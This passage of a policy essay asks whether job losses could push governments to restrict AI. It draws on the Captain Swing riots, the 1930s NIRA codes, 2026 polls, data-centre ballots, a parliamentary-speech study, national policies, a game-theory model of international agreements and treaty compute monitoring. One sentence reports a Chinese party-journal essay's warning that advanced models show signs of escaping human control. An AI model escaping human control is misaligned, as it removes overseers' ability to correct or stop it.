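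Research cited by Frey and his co-authors found that the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s were about 50% more likely where farmers had adopted threshing machines. The government punished the rioters harshly, yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Tariffs on imported grain protected British farmers at the time, so giving up a machine cost them less than it would have cost a cotton mill that exported its cloth. If that is part of the explanation, protectionism makes it easier to limit technology, because companies protected by a tariff can survive without the cheapest methods.

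American ports are a modern example. A port cannot move abroad, and its customers have few alternatives. The union contract that took effect at East and Gulf Coast ports in 2025 bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Donald Trump publicly supported the dockworkers on this point in December 2024, although he wants the United States to lead the world in AI.

### The American codes of 1933 to 1935

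During the Depression, many American officials, including President Roosevelt, believed machines had added to unemployment. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once the president approved it. Codes set minimum wages and maximum working hours, and some also limited machinery. Cotton mills could run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. Later orders, listed in *Codes of Fair Competition*, further limited machine hours in parts of the industry, such as fine goods and wide bed sheeting. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* lists limits on new machinery in other codes, including the one for alloy castings.

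These limits helped factory owners at least as much as workers. Suppose a mill employs 100 people on each of three shifts. If the code allows only two shifts, 100 people lose their jobs, unless the mill shortens everyone's hours or its orders go to a mill that has spare workers. The owners gain because less cloth reaches the market and prices rise. Taylor (2007) compared 66 industries month by month and found that output grew significantly more slowly while the codes operated. Restrictions on new capacity were among the provisions that reduced output most effectively. A company that already used AI heavily might likewise support a rule that stopped new competitors from adopting it.

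Compliance with the recovery programme's codes broke down in 1934. In *An anatomy of a cartel*, Taylor and Klein (2008) argue that companies obeyed at first because they expected customers to boycott any firm that lost the Blue Eagle, the programme's emblem, and that many stopped once they realised a boycott was unlikely. In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the codes unconstitutional.

The act also let the president restrict imports that undermined a code. Without that power, a foreign mill running three shifts could have undersold an American mill limited to two. Governments that limited the use of AI today would probably want a similar power, so limits meant to protect workers from AI could lead to protectionism.

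The debate about machines and jobs largely ended after 1940. The Second World War made productivity more important, according to an Econlib discussion of Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate. This fits Frey's argument about rivalry between states. But the war also ended mass unemployment, which would have quietened the debate anyway.

### Polls and ballots in 2026

Most Americans already think AI is moving too quickly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said so, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

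People give nothing up by telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast, and similar opinions have had little effect before. In 2017, 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, but Congress did not impose any. A person's fear that AI will cause extinction also doesn't show what they would want after losing a job.

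Data centres are the one part of the industry that many Americans have been able to vote on. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes restricted something AI developers need, but for reasons that had little to do with lost jobs. Each vote covers only one place, so a developer can often build somewhere else.

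Voters' views on AI are harder to infer from the midterm elections held the same day. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in Transformer, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It still concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, because groups campaigning for AI safety did well and those funded by the industry did poorly.

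### How parties talk about AI and work

Politicians talk about AI much more favourably than these polls might suggest. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for AI terms narrowed these to 19,411. A language model that did not know the speakers' parties then selected the 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work and recorded what each one proposed. In 538 test cases, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was relevant.

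| Proposed response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workplace rights, robot taxes, moratoria |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

Of the speeches by radical-left politicians that took a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to work. Among liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80–86% of speeches described AI as an opportunity and about a third described it as a threat, since a speech could do both. Greens proposed regulating AI about as often as promoting it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards promoting AI.

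Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as other right-wing politicians do, stressing national strength and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising, because earlier research linked the radical right's support to workers whose jobs machines could do. In most countries, a voter who wanted AI restricted to protect jobs would find few allies outside the left. That could change quickly if layoffs gave parties a reason to compete over the issue. Only about 0.6% of speeches in early 2026 were about AI and work, though that was three times the share in 2023.

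The study probably overstates support for limiting AI to save jobs. Copyright and the protection of creative work was the largest topic within regulation, at 36.1%. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the regulation responses, or about 6% of all proposed responses. The category also combines workplace rules with moratoria, so it can't show how many politicians wanted to stop the development of stronger models.

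Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after accounting for ideology and country. This may be because governing parties are responsible for growth, although the comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's views. If taking office does make parties more favourable to AI, a party that wins an election by promising to restrict AI may restrict it less than its voters expect.

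### What governments have done so far

| | Limits on AI at work | Limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal limit | Local restrictions on data centres; a proposed national moratorium |
| China | Rulings against some dismissals | Safety standards planned, no announced cap |
| European Union | Some uses banned, wider duties from December 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |
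| India | Permission needed for layoffs in large factories, but not in offices | None specific to AI |

In the United States, the most modest proposal would only collect information. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs and unfilled jobs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter.

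Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further. In October 2025 he warned in a report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, and he proposed a robot tax. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. That bill and the reporting bill will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered obstacles to American leadership.

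No large economy has a general automation tax. South Korea came closest in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Newspapers called this reduction the world's first robot tax.

China promotes AI but also protects some of the workers AI replaces. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. That December, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change that would let it end his contract. A court in Hangzhou ruled against another employer on similar grounds in a case published in 2026.

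Such rulings make automation more expensive without preventing it. In China, normal severance pay is one month's wages for each year worked, and compensation for an unlawful dismissal is twice that. An employee with ten years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month would receive 200,000 yuan instead of 100,000. If AI saves the company 8,000 yuan a month, it recovers the extra 100,000 yuan in about a year.

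The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has banned most systems that detect workers' emotions since February 2025. It also classes systems used to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, and employers will have to tell their staff before using them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules govern how employers use AI to manage workers, but do not stop them from replacing workers with it.

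Indian law gives little protection to the workers most exposed to AI. Factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need the government's permission for layoffs, but software companies and call centres do not. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government also said it saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. An Indian law against automation would do little for call-centre staff, since their American clients can cancel the contract and use AI in the United States.

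### Limits on use and limits on development

A clerk who loses her job to AI is replaced by a model that already exists, so she would gain little if governments halted the training of stronger models. Suppose current models could do 20% of the work in her industry and companies have automated only 5%. Companies could still automate another 15% after a halt. A rule limiting her employer's use of AI would help her immediately, while a halt would mainly protect people whose jobs AI cannot yet do, such as surgeons and plumbers. They have less reason to be angry because they still have their jobs.

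Only a few countries have companies that develop the most advanced models, so most governments, such as Portugal's and Chile's, can regulate what employers do with AI but can't slow its development. Countries that do have these companies risk a military disadvantage if they limit them. The United States could stop insurers from replacing clerks with AI while its armed forces went on using the best models, but if it stopped its laboratories from developing better ones, it would have to trust China to stop too. Limits on use still put companies at a disadvantage, mainly in industries that face foreign competition. Hospitals, schools, courts and ports face little foreign competition, so governments are likely to limit AI there first.

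Organised professions would push in the same direction. Doctors and lawyers already have licensing bodies and can ask for a rule that a qualified person must approve each diagnosis or contract. Such a rule protects a known group of people, who will campaign for it. The benefits of slower AI development would be spread across everybody, so any one group would have less reason to campaign for that.

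Limits on use could slow development by reducing what AI companies earn. Suppose a developer makes $50 billion a year, half of it from businesses. If countries that account for 40% of those business sales adopt rules that cut their purchases by a quarter, the developer loses $2.5 billion, or 5% of its revenue. That would hardly stop it from training the next model. But if the United States, China and the European Union all adopted strict rules, investors might conclude that much of the expected market was gone.

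Data centre restrictions slow AI development but leave current uses alone. They have attracted more votes than other limits on development because data centres, unlike training runs, directly affect people living nearby. Popular anger can therefore slow the development of stronger models, but anger about electricity bills may matter more than anger about layoffs.

### When several countries could agree

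Whether two rival governments could agree to limit AI development depends on how much each would gain politically. Let $a$ be the political gain from limiting AI when voters are angry or the government fears unrest, and $e$ the economic growth the country gives up. If only one country limits AI, it also loses $f$ by falling behind, and the other gains $g$ by pulling ahead. If neither limits AI, each gets 0.

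| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both limit AI | $a - e$ |
| A country limits AI alone | $a - e - f$ |
| A country carries on while the other limits AI | $g$ |

A government will keep an agreement if $a - e$ is at least $g$, and will limit AI alone if $a - e$ is at least $f$. With invented values of $e = 2$, $g = 3$ and $f = 6$, its behaviour changes as the political gain rises:

| Political gain $a$ | Behaviour |
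|---|---|
| Below 2 | Rejects limits even if its rival accepts them |
| 2 to 5 | Wants an agreement but would gain by cheating |
| 5 to 8 | Keeps an agreement if it trusts its rival to do the same |
| Above 8 | Limits AI alone |

Layoffs in one country are therefore not enough. If the political gain were 7 in the United States and 3 in China, China would cheat and the United States, expecting this, would not sign. If layoffs raised the gain to 6 or 7 in both countries, each would keep its promise as long as it could check on the other. A worldwide recession is probably the most likely cause of layoffs in both, because companies in many countries might automate at once. But a recession would also make lost growth more painful, which would raise $e$.

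Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. In his framework, each country does better by carrying on regardless of what the others do, like a government between 2 and 5 in the example. He thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to check. He points out that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But countries already at war have unusually little reason for restraint, so this is weak evidence of how the United States and China would act in peacetime.

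Working hours, another of his examples, give more reason for hope. He cites research showing that yearly hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, even though companies and countries were competing throughout. In 1919, after strikes and revolutions in much of Europe, delegates from about 40 countries adopted a convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Several countries passed eight-hour laws around then. But Britain and the United States never ratified the convention, and France and Italy ratified it only on condition that their competitors did too. Pressure in many countries at once produced national laws much more readily than a binding international agreement.

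In China, pressure to limit AI development might come more from the leadership's own fears than from layoffs. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control. The same month, China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. American politicians could then agree to a deal because voters fear for their jobs, while Chinese leaders agree because they fear losing control of AI.

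Each side would have to monitor the other's computing power. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity, for a total of $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. The European Union presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and this site would pass that threshold in less than three days. If an agreement set the limit at $10^{27}$ operations for each model, the site would take about 290 days to reach it. Inspectors who visited twice a year could catch a violation only if they had reliable records of what the chips had been doing, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers.

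Satellites can find a very large data centre by its buildings and power supply. Ten smaller sites of 10,000 chips each could together do the same work and would be harder to find. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many advanced chips each country had made or bought, and where they were. Better training methods could also produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, so the two governments would have to lower the limit from time to time.

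An agreement on the use of AI at work would need less secrecy but far more inspectors, since millions of employers could break it. Governments could start by exchanging figures on layoffs and unfilled jobs, like those the Hawley–Warner bill would collect. They would also need penalties that companies expected them to enforce. In 1934, American officials could easily find out whether a cotton mill was running a third shift, but the industry codes failed once mill owners stopped expecting punishment.
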